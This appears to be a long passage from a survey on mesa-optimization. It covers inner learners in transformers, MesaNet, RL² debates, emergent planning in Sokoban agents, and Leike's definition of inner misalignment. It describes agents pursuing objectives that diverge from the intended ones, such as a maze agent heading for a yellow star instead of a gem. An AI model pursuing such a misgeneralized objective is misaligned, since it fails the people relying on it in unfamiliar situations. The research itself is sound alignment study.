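Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, asked whether inner learners also appear in a transformer trained only to predict what comes next. They generated sequences from simulated systems in which a matrix $W^*$ turns each state into the next one, with some noise. The transformer received the states one at a time, and its loss was the squared error of its prediction of the next state. The researchers drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so memorizing one matrix would not help.

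They hypothesized a two-stage algorithm. The first layer would join each state to the one before it, which creates a training set of "input, next state" pairs inside the network. Later layers would use gradient steps to fit a matrix $\Phi$ to these pairs by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2,$$

and would apply it to the current state to predict the next one.

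The evidence for the joining stage is good. The researchers used *probes*, small linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. A probe could recover the state at step 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at step 50. When the observations showed only part of the system's state, the first layer carried information from more steps back, as the theory requires.

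The evidence for the fitting stage is clearest in the simplest network, a single linear attention layer that received the pairs ready-made. Its trained weights visibly matched the gradient-step construction, and its outputs matched too once the researchers had fitted the step size and the starting value of $\Phi$. In a network with six such layers, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 weights with almost no loss in accuracy. But the researchers found this formula hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they relied on less direct evidence for deeper networks. Probes could read off the next state more accurately from later layers and from longer sequences. At every sequence length, standard transformers with three and seven layers also had almost the same error as three and seven steps, respectively, of an optimizer that the researchers had built by hand. They had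 tuned this optimizer for its own performance, not to imitate the network.

Matching error curves are weaker evidence than matching weights, since any good predictor must come close to the least-squares answer on these sequences. The agreement at two different depths makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show which computation the network performs.

A mistake the transformers made is stronger evidence of an inner learner. Once the transformers were trained, the researchers gave them ordinary regression problems, a task they had never seen, as sequences of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\ldots$. Their error rose at first, then fell as they saw more examples. A learner that treats every neighbouring pair as an example would learn from the meaningless $y_1\to x_2$ as well as from $x_1\to y_1$. Ordinary least squares showed the same early rise when given the same overlapping pairs. The transformers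 performed considerably better when the researchers inserted a trained separator between the examples.

D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, found a similar result for sequences of symbols. Each symbol in their sequences depends on one of the last $m$ symbols, and each sequence has its own hidden probabilities for how far back to look. All sequences share one table of which symbol tends to follow which. If, according to this table, the symbol one step back would produce the current symbol with probability 0.6 and the symbol two steps back with probability 0.2, the first gets 0.75 of the credit for producing the current symbol and the second gets 0.25. Adding up the credit over the sequence and applying softmax gives one step of *mirror descent*, a relative of gradient descent that suits probabilities. D'Angelo and Flammarion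 prove that this method is a first-order approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Three-layer transformers they trained from scratch learned the shared table and closely matched the method in their predictions and attention patterns.

### Language models trained on real text

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like these are weak evidence about real language models. Even if some setting of a transformer's weights carries out gradient descent on some task, that doesn't show that ordinary text prediction leads to such weights.

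One study compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For in-context learning, the model read up to eight labelled examples in its prompt. For gradient descent, its weights were adjusted on the same examples and the prompt contained none. In-context learning was generally more accurate on four text-classification datasets. Gradient descent got 36% to 49% of answers right with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%. The two methods' lists of the ten most likely next words also overlapped less than the lists from two in-context runs with the same examples in different orders.

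The effect of example order is another argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the examples' gradients, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers considerably. Variants of gradient descent that process examples one by one are also sensitive to order, though much less than LLaMA was.

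This rules out the claim that in-context learning in such a model equals ordinary gradient descent on its own weights. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the model fits a small temporary rule in its activations, as in the synthetic experiments. Shen and colleagues tried to test this second claim too, by training only selected weights in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they couldn't search everywhere such a rule might be. They also point out that the published constructions need matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are much denser. This is a poor objection, because the same computation could be done by matrices with few zeros after a change of coordinates.

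*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the same two meanings of "gradient descent" and also finds little support for the stronger one. Dai and colleagues had reported that examples in the prompt change a language model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning does. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which can't learn in context. On one measure of similarity, the untrained model scored as high as the trained one or higher on four of five datasets, and both scores were low. On another measure, the trained model scored higher on some datasets. Deutch and colleagues also point out that a layer reading a prompt can use only the output of earlier layers, whereas a layer's gradient also depends on later ones.

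The claims have since become more modest. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies language models that improve their answers after reading earlier attempts with scores. It proves that attention *can* weight past attempts by reward, much as REINFORCE does, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Matching and recognizing

If language models don't run gradient descent on their prompts, they may do something simpler. Gibson and colleagues, whose April 2026 study of Markov chains provided the two thresholds for memorization, also traced the circuits behind each behaviour. They cut the connections in a two-layer transformer one at a time to see which cuts changed its predictions.

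Networks that generalized to new chains used a *statistical induction head*. Its first layer joins each symbol with the one before it, much like the joining stage in von Oswald and colleagues' networks. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next, which is counting and needs no gradient. If B followed A seven times out of ten, the network predicts B after A with a probability of about 0.7.

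Networks that had memorized their chains used a different circuit, the *task recognition head*. It turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers, averages these lists over the sequence, and uses the average, called a *task vector*, to look up the stored chain. When the researchers copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a network reading chain A, the network predicted as if it were reading chain B. Probes suggest that the vector encodes how probable each stored chain is. With enough training chains and a long enough vector, this circuit can also generalize to new chains.

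Larger models seem to depend more on recognizing the task. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a comparison of several language models by Yin and Steinhardt, who found that the larger ones depend mainly on attention heads that carry a compact description of the task, and that induction heads may be precursors to those heads. This would explain some of the gap in Shen and colleagues' results, since a model that recognizes "sort news by topic" from eight examples can use what it already knows, while gradient descent has to learn the task from those examples.

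### MesaNet

Instead of looking for an optimizer inside a transformer, one can put it there. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models from layers that solve a least-squares problem at every word. From everything read so far, the layer finds the matrix that best maps keys to values:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\tfrac12\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}\,\|v_i-\Phi k_i\|^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top).$$

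The weights $\zeta_{ti}$ let the layer forget old material, and $\Lambda$ penalizes large entries in $\Phi$. The output is

$$\hat\Phi_tq_t=G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}v_ik_i^\top,\quad H_t=\sum_{i\le t}\zeta_{ti}k_ik_i^\top.$$

Without the inverse, this would be linear attention. The inverse corrects the query for overlap between the keys. In the earlier example, with no forgetting and no penalty, $H$ is $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the correction turns the query $(2,1)$ into $(1,0)$. The matches become 1, 0 and 1, so the output is $2+0+1=3$, which is correct, whereas one gradient step gave 2.

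Unlike a transformer, the layer needs to store only the running sums $G$ and $H$, so its memory doesn't grow with the text. It computes the correction with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method, usually in 30 steps. With zero steps, the layer reduces to *gated linear attention*. DeltaNet, another competing layer, takes one gradient step on the squared error for each new word.

The models in the table have one billion parameters and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the reasoning tests are those where a longer context helps.

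| Layer | Reasoning | Recall from the context | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| Gated linear attention | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet did best among the fixed-memory designs and about matched the transformer at predicting text overall. It predicted better than the transformer early in a document and worse later, and it was much worse at recalling details. On texts longer than those in training, MesaNet kept working while the standard transformer broke down, but a transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens did about as well as MesaNet. The solver adds a lot of arithmetic, but stopping it once its answer is accurate enough cut the average from 30 steps to about 9 without hurting predictions.

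These results show that exact fitting is useful for predicting text, but not that ordinary transformers do it. The transformer's much better recall suggests that they also do something else.

In MesaNet, people specify the optimizer and the squared-error form of the inner objective, while training sets the keys and values, which determine the inputs and targets the layer fits. With learned optimizers, by contrast, people specify the inner objective and training finds the optimizer.

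### Who put the inner learner there?

The cases can be arranged by how much of the inner learner people specified.

| Case | What people supplied | What training found |
|---|---|---|
| MesaNet | A least-squares solver in each layer | What to fit |
| Attention layer trained on regression tasks | Labelled examples from many tasks | A gradient step |
| Transformer trained to predict simulated systems | Sequences, each with a new hidden rule | Joining neighbours, then apparently fitting a rule |
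| Language model trained on text | Text | In-context learning by a mechanism still in dispute |

The middle rows are more alike than their labels suggest, because drawing a new matrix for every sequence makes each sequence a task, even if nobody marks the examples and answers. Von Oswald and colleagues did this to imitate the variety of real text. If they had used only a few matrices, their transformers might well have memorized them, as the regression networks trained on few tasks did.

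Researchers have measured some similarities between learners trained on many tasks and learners that emerge in networks trained only to predict. In single linear attention layers, both kinds of training produced weights that perform a gradient step. Both kinds of learner also make smaller errors as context grows, much as an explicit optimizer does. Transformers trained to predict simulated systems could also solve regression problems they had never trained on.

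Extending these findings to language models assumes that ordinary text acts like a large collection of tasks with fresh hidden rules. It also assumes that the circuits found in small transformers appear in models thousands of times larger and trained on far messier data, which the comparisons with LLaMA give some reason to doubt. It is a further assumption that such an inner learner has any objective beyond fitting the text it is given, since the experiments tested only how well the networks predict and how they do it.

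## Do deliberately built learners tell us about accidental ones?

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued about whether RL² agents are evidence about inner optimizers that nobody planned. The argument began with Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020). Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, had worked on the original bandit experiments. He had said in an interview that his group did not set out to build a learner. They had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm had appeared "out of thin air". A system with memory, reinforcement learning to set its weights, and a sequence of similar tasks seemed to be enough.

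Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce mesa-optimizers. He found this alarming because a great many systems meet the three conditions, including some whose designers never wanted an inner optimizer.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. In a slot-machine task, the best policy has to depend on past rewards, since nothing else indicates which machine is better. Reinforcement learning usually finds good policies, so one should expect a trained network to base its choices on past rewards, and seeing one do so should not change anyone's views. Shah accepted that the network had learned a learning algorithm. But the experiments had only looked at the behaviour of a good policy, which many different internal algorithms can produce, so he considered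 the paper "~zero evidence" that the weights encode a search. Hubinger agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about the internal structure of models.

Shah also argued that if "search" is defined so broadly that any fast learner counts, then every generally intelligent agent is a mesa-optimizer, so the experiments give us no more reason to expect future agents to be mesa-optimizers.

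Scholl asked why experienced researchers had presented the result as a discovery if it was predictable. Shah conceded that this was some evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to people in the field. But the concession doesn't affect his main argument, because a result can surprise its discoverers and still follow from theory.

Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that the learned policy might simply choose whichever picture had given the best rewards over the last ten steps 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise, without considering possible actions and evaluating them. Someone pointed out in reply that this play-the-winner rule is suboptimal, and that researchers in the field think the networks do better by tracking the statistics that a Bayesian learner needs. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison with optimal agents supports the reply, but it answers only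 the suggestion that the networks are crude. A network that tracks these statistics perfectly can still use a simple rule to turn them into a choice, so Shah's objection stands.

Abram Demski applied his earlier distinction between selection and control to this dispute. Thermostat-like controllers sound less dangerous than systems that search, because they don't plan with a model of the world. But Demski still worried that a controller running an inner reinforcement learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in unexpected ways.

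Demski also doubted that every apparent inner learner should be called one. Suppose a wet day makes rain more likely on the next day. A forecaster that knows this will predict more rain after one wet day, which looks like learning from a single example, although it only applies a fixed rule. If the weather's patterns also drift, the rule has to use more and more of the recent past, and at some point it becomes reasonable to call it a learning algorithm. He expected networks to move further toward such algorithms as they grow. He came to think that inner alignment problems would be frequent, but said this view came mostly from thinking the issues through and that the experiments provided only a little evidence.

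### Is almost every agent an RL² agent?

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, extends Botvinick's point. According to the post, RL² needs four ingredients: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with the agent's past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. Most games and robotics environments supply the first two. Useful agents usually need memory, and those without one can sometimes store information in the environment instead. Even "solve this maze" is a distribution of tasks if the starting position varies, or if the agent sometimes acts at random and so reaches the same place by different routes.

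The point about tasks is the weak one. An agent that can see its position doesn't need to learn anything to handle a new starting position, because one fixed policy works for all of them. Learning helps only when tasks differ in a hidden way that changes the best action, and the agent can discover the difference in time to use it. Conjecture concedes that the argument is somewhat pedantic and uses it mainly to suggest that RL² isn't sharply distinct from ordinary adaptation. That also supports Shah, since it makes RL² agents unremarkable.

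Conjecture doesn't consider RL² dangerous in itself and worries about planning. Its main reason to expect planning is the form of the ideal policy,

$$P(a_t\mid h_t)=\int P(a_t\mid\psi,h_t)\,P(\psi\mid h_t)\,d\psi,$$

where $h_t$ is the history, $\psi$ the hidden task and $a_t$ the optimal action. An agent could approximate the integral by imagining a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each by predicting consequences, and weighting the results by how likely each task is. That would resemble planning. However, the formula specifies the answer and not the method. The ideal coin predictor solves an integral of the same form by adding one to a count and dividing, without imagining any coins. Conjecture allows for this, and describes its evidence as only a weak indication.

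Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected that the post might not describe a safety problem. If engineers build a system that already plans, and it then learns to plan better, he finds this no more alarming than an AI reading a book on operations management. If they build one without a planner, he suspected that it wouldn't work well enough to be dangerous, even if some planning arose during training. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this and that evolution, which had no planner in its "source code", produced humans. The post's author replied that learned methods often outperform hand-written ones, so a learned planner might too. If Byrnes is right, RL² agents are evidence about a kind of system that won't matter much.

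### Training can produce inner learners, but does it do so unasked?

Scholl's worry combines four claims: training can produce inner learners, it often does so without anyone intending it, these learners search for whatever scores well on a stored objective, and that objective differs from the outer one. The experiments on deliberately built learners bear on each claim differently.

Deliberately built learners show that training *can* produce inner learners, because one example is enough. It doesn't matter that researchers chose the tasks or that Wang and colleagues used networks with only 48 memory units in their bandit experiments. Simple tasks even help, because researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal strategy for a few kinds of bandit if they know the task distribution. In those cases they could show that trained networks adapt nearly as well as any learner could. Nobody can run this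 check on a language model, because nobody knows the distribution of tasks in its training text. Mikulik and colleagues published such a comparison at NeurIPS in 2020, and a reviewer objected that success on a two-armed bandit is no evidence that such methods scale to complex agents.

Whether inner learners often arise *unasked* is a question about frequency, and here the choice of tasks matters a great deal. Consider again the two mirror-image machines, which pay with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose that a fair coin decides which is better on only a fraction $p$ of days, and that on all other days it is the left one. After a loss on the left, the right machine is the better bet only if

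$$\frac p2\times0.8>\Bigl(1-\frac p2\Bigr)\times0.2,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed 0.4. With two pulls a day and any smaller $p$, the best policy is to pull left twice and ignore the result. In the original example $p$ was 1.

Longer lifetimes make learning worthwhile more often. With $p=0.1$, an agent should switch once the left machine has lost three more times than it has won, so learning can help in a day of only four pulls. But switching after three straight losses raises the average total by only about 0.01 coins, from about 3.08. An outer loop with noisy estimates of reward could easily miss a gain that small. Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks never explored in a task where exploring was slightly better, so training does miss such gains. Ordinary training probably contains many tasks where adapting helps a little, and experiments built around adapting can't show how often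 networks learn to adapt in those tasks.

A simple model by Hubinger and colleagues gives a reason to expect more inner optimization as environments become more varied. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can do, $N$ the number of situations that each need their own strategy, and $x$ the optimization that the trained model does for itself in each situation. Building a model that can do $x$ costs training $f(x)$. Training spreads the remainder over all situations, so the best choice is

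$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ and $P=10{,}000$, the best $x$ is 5 for 10 situations, 50 for 100, and 100 for 200 or more, where it uses up the whole budget. Raventós and colleagues' regression networks fit the direction of this prediction, since they stored the tasks when there were few but found a general method when there were many. However, the model assumes that situations have nothing in common, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves call its assumptions questionable. In 2019 they expected that inducing mesa-optimization in the systems of the day would require an artificial set-up designed for it.

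Large language models are the best place to look for learners that nobody set out to build, and the evidence on whether they learn from reward is mixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of their previous answers to a task, each with a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. The answers improved as the list grew, on tasks including arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance fell when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the list. They concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while the model runs. They called their argument a "duck test", meaning that because the process behaves like reinforcement learning, it probably is.

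Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the same kind of prompt by falsifying the rewards. They reversed them, so that the best attempts got the lowest scores, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. The model still improved, and the curves barely changed. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also helped about as much as real ones. In a further test, six models saw the same five attempts at a programming problem with true or false rewards. Out of 360 pairings of a model with a problem, true rewards beat having no examples, random rewards and reversed rewards in only 14. (Ties counted against the true rewards, so a problem that a model solved every time under all conditions would not count as sensitive to reward.)

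When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their bandit agent's inputs, its performance fell to chance. Part of the reason is that only the reward reveals which slot machine is better, whereas a programming problem states what the program should do. The agent had also trained on thousands of tasks where it could score well only by using the reward. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which leading language models, without targeted training, often explored in brittle or inconsistent ways when playing bandit games. Language models do adapt to their context without being deliberately trained to, but an inner learner like the one RL² produces, which explores and follows reward, seems to need training that rewards those behaviors.

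### Do inner learners search?

Deliberately built learners help least with this claim. Near-optimal play in a small bandit doesn't require search, and the NeurIPS reviewer noted that Mikulik and colleagues' networks could not look ahead the way chess programs do.

Scholl gave two examples that seemed to him hard to explain without search. One was the maze agent of Duan and colleagues, which had to find a target. The other was a two-step task that Wang and colleagues used to test whether their network planned with a model of the environment. In such tasks, a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and one place gives better rewards for a while. Suppose left usually leads to place A and right to place B. The agent chooses left, ends up in B by chance, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats whatever was just rewarded will choose left again, while one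 that plans with a model of the environment will choose right, because right usually leads to B.

Wang and colleagues took their network's behaviour as evidence for the second kind of learner. But a network could behave the same way by keeping a single guess about which place is currently good and always choosing right when the guess is B. It would use the structure of the task without looking ahead, because training in the outer loop would already have built the consequences of each choice into this habit. Behaviour that seems to require planning is therefore weak evidence of planning, at least in small tasks that the network has practised many times.

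The best evidence of learned search comes from an agent that wasn't a meta-learner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had not been given a planner or a model of the game. They trained small probes on the network's memory to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network extended, rejected and replaced these routes as it computed. When they overwrote the internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

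*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) describes much of the mechanism that a Sokoban network uses to plan. Some of the network's weights encode how each push changes a box's position, and they extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last steps so that another route can replace it.

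Conjecture had asked for this kind of study in its post, since the only evidence of planning in such agents at the time was their behaviour. The findings also count a little against Byrnes's hunch, because networks of this type have outperformed MuZero, an agent with a built-in planner, at Sokoban. But solving a box puzzle is very different from the dangerous planning he had in mind. The planning also didn't arise entirely by accident, because the network's design lets it compute for three rounds before each move, and researchers use Sokoban because it requires thinking ahead.

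Search and learning seem to be separate abilities. The Sokoban agent searches but sees the whole board, so it has nothing hidden to learn about it, while the bandit agents learn but show no sign of search. It is also unclear whether the Sokoban agent stores an *objective* in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its plans grow backwards from the targets, so the aim of reaching the targets may be built into how it forms plans, with no separate score for comparing plans.

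### Do their objectives diverge from the outer one?

Some commenters on Scholl's post thought the experiments were, if anything, reassuring. One argued that the outer loop had selected the inner learner because it was better at the task the outer loop was training. If circumstances changed, further training would correct the inner learner, so its objective could hardly become unrecognizable. Scholl himself remarked that if brains contain nested learners of this kind, people function surprisingly well. But the correction the commenter described works only while training continues, and the concern is about systems that are no longer being trained and face unfamiliar situations.

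RL² agents are also a poor place to look for divergence because they receive the reward as an input. An agent that has learned to follow this signal doesn't need its own representation of what is valuable. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, defined the problem using agents that never see the reward, like the one in the casino variant from *What is inner alignment?*. These agents need their own stand-in for the function $f$ that produces the reward. Leike calls such an agent inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired one on the tasks it gets after training.

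If the machines in the casino variant later show kinds of readings that the agent rarely saw in training, its stand-in may be wrong, and the agent will then explore and exploit competently in pursuit of the wrong quantity. As a real case, he cites Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in mazes. When they then offered it a red gem and a yellow star, it consistently went for the star.

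Leike's definition is useful because an experimenter who knows $f$ can measure the mismatch. When the tasks are known, the experimenter can also use the computed optimum to tell whether an agent pursues the wrong objective or pursues the right one badly. But the definition assumes that the agent represents a reward function. An agent with conditional habits doesn't, and could fail in the same mazes because it had learned to walk towards yellow things. So far, nobody has shown which kind of agent RL² training produces.

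The learned reward functions of Singh, Zheng and their colleagues differ from the outer objective, but the differences were useful because the learners were slow. A memory-based learner adapts quickly and has no separate reward function, so these results don't show that it would develop such differences.

Leike thinks ordinary methods can handle the problem he defines. If designers have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the agent on those tasks. They would also have to notice that the tasks had changed and prevent harm until the retraining took effect. He doubts that his examples would surprise anyone who has worked on meta-reinforcement learning, and he thinks the most important next milestone is to find failures that do surprise practitioners.

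### An experiment that could carry the evidence across

The missing comparison is between networks that differ only in how deliberately they were trained to learn. Researchers could train agents on small mazes with Leike's hidden reward, where yellow gems are always the valuable objects. In a fraction $p$ of lifetimes, one door would be locked, and the agent could find out which only by trying it and remembering. Training with $p=1$ is deliberate meta-learning, while $p=0.01$ is closer to ordinary training, in which agents need to adapt only occasionally. Because the mazes are small, researchers could compute the best policy for every $p$ and count ignoring locked doors as a failure only when the best policy learns about them.

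The researchers would repeat this with larger networks and longer lifetimes, and count how many training runs produce a learner. They could then apply Bush and colleagues' procedure to each learner by probing for plans and for the object the agent is heading to, watching the plans form, and overwriting the represented goal. If the agent replans to reach the new goal, including around locked doors, it has a stored objective that guides its search. Offering the agent red gems and yellow stars would show whether that objective is the intended one.

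If such learners still appeared at small $p$, and became more common as networks grew, the deliberate cases would be good models of accidental ones. If they disappeared well before learning stopped improving performance, the deliberate cases would mostly reflect their designers' choice of tasks. Researchers should then apply the same probes and edits to an agent trained for some other purpose, because only that test involves a learner that nobody set out to build.
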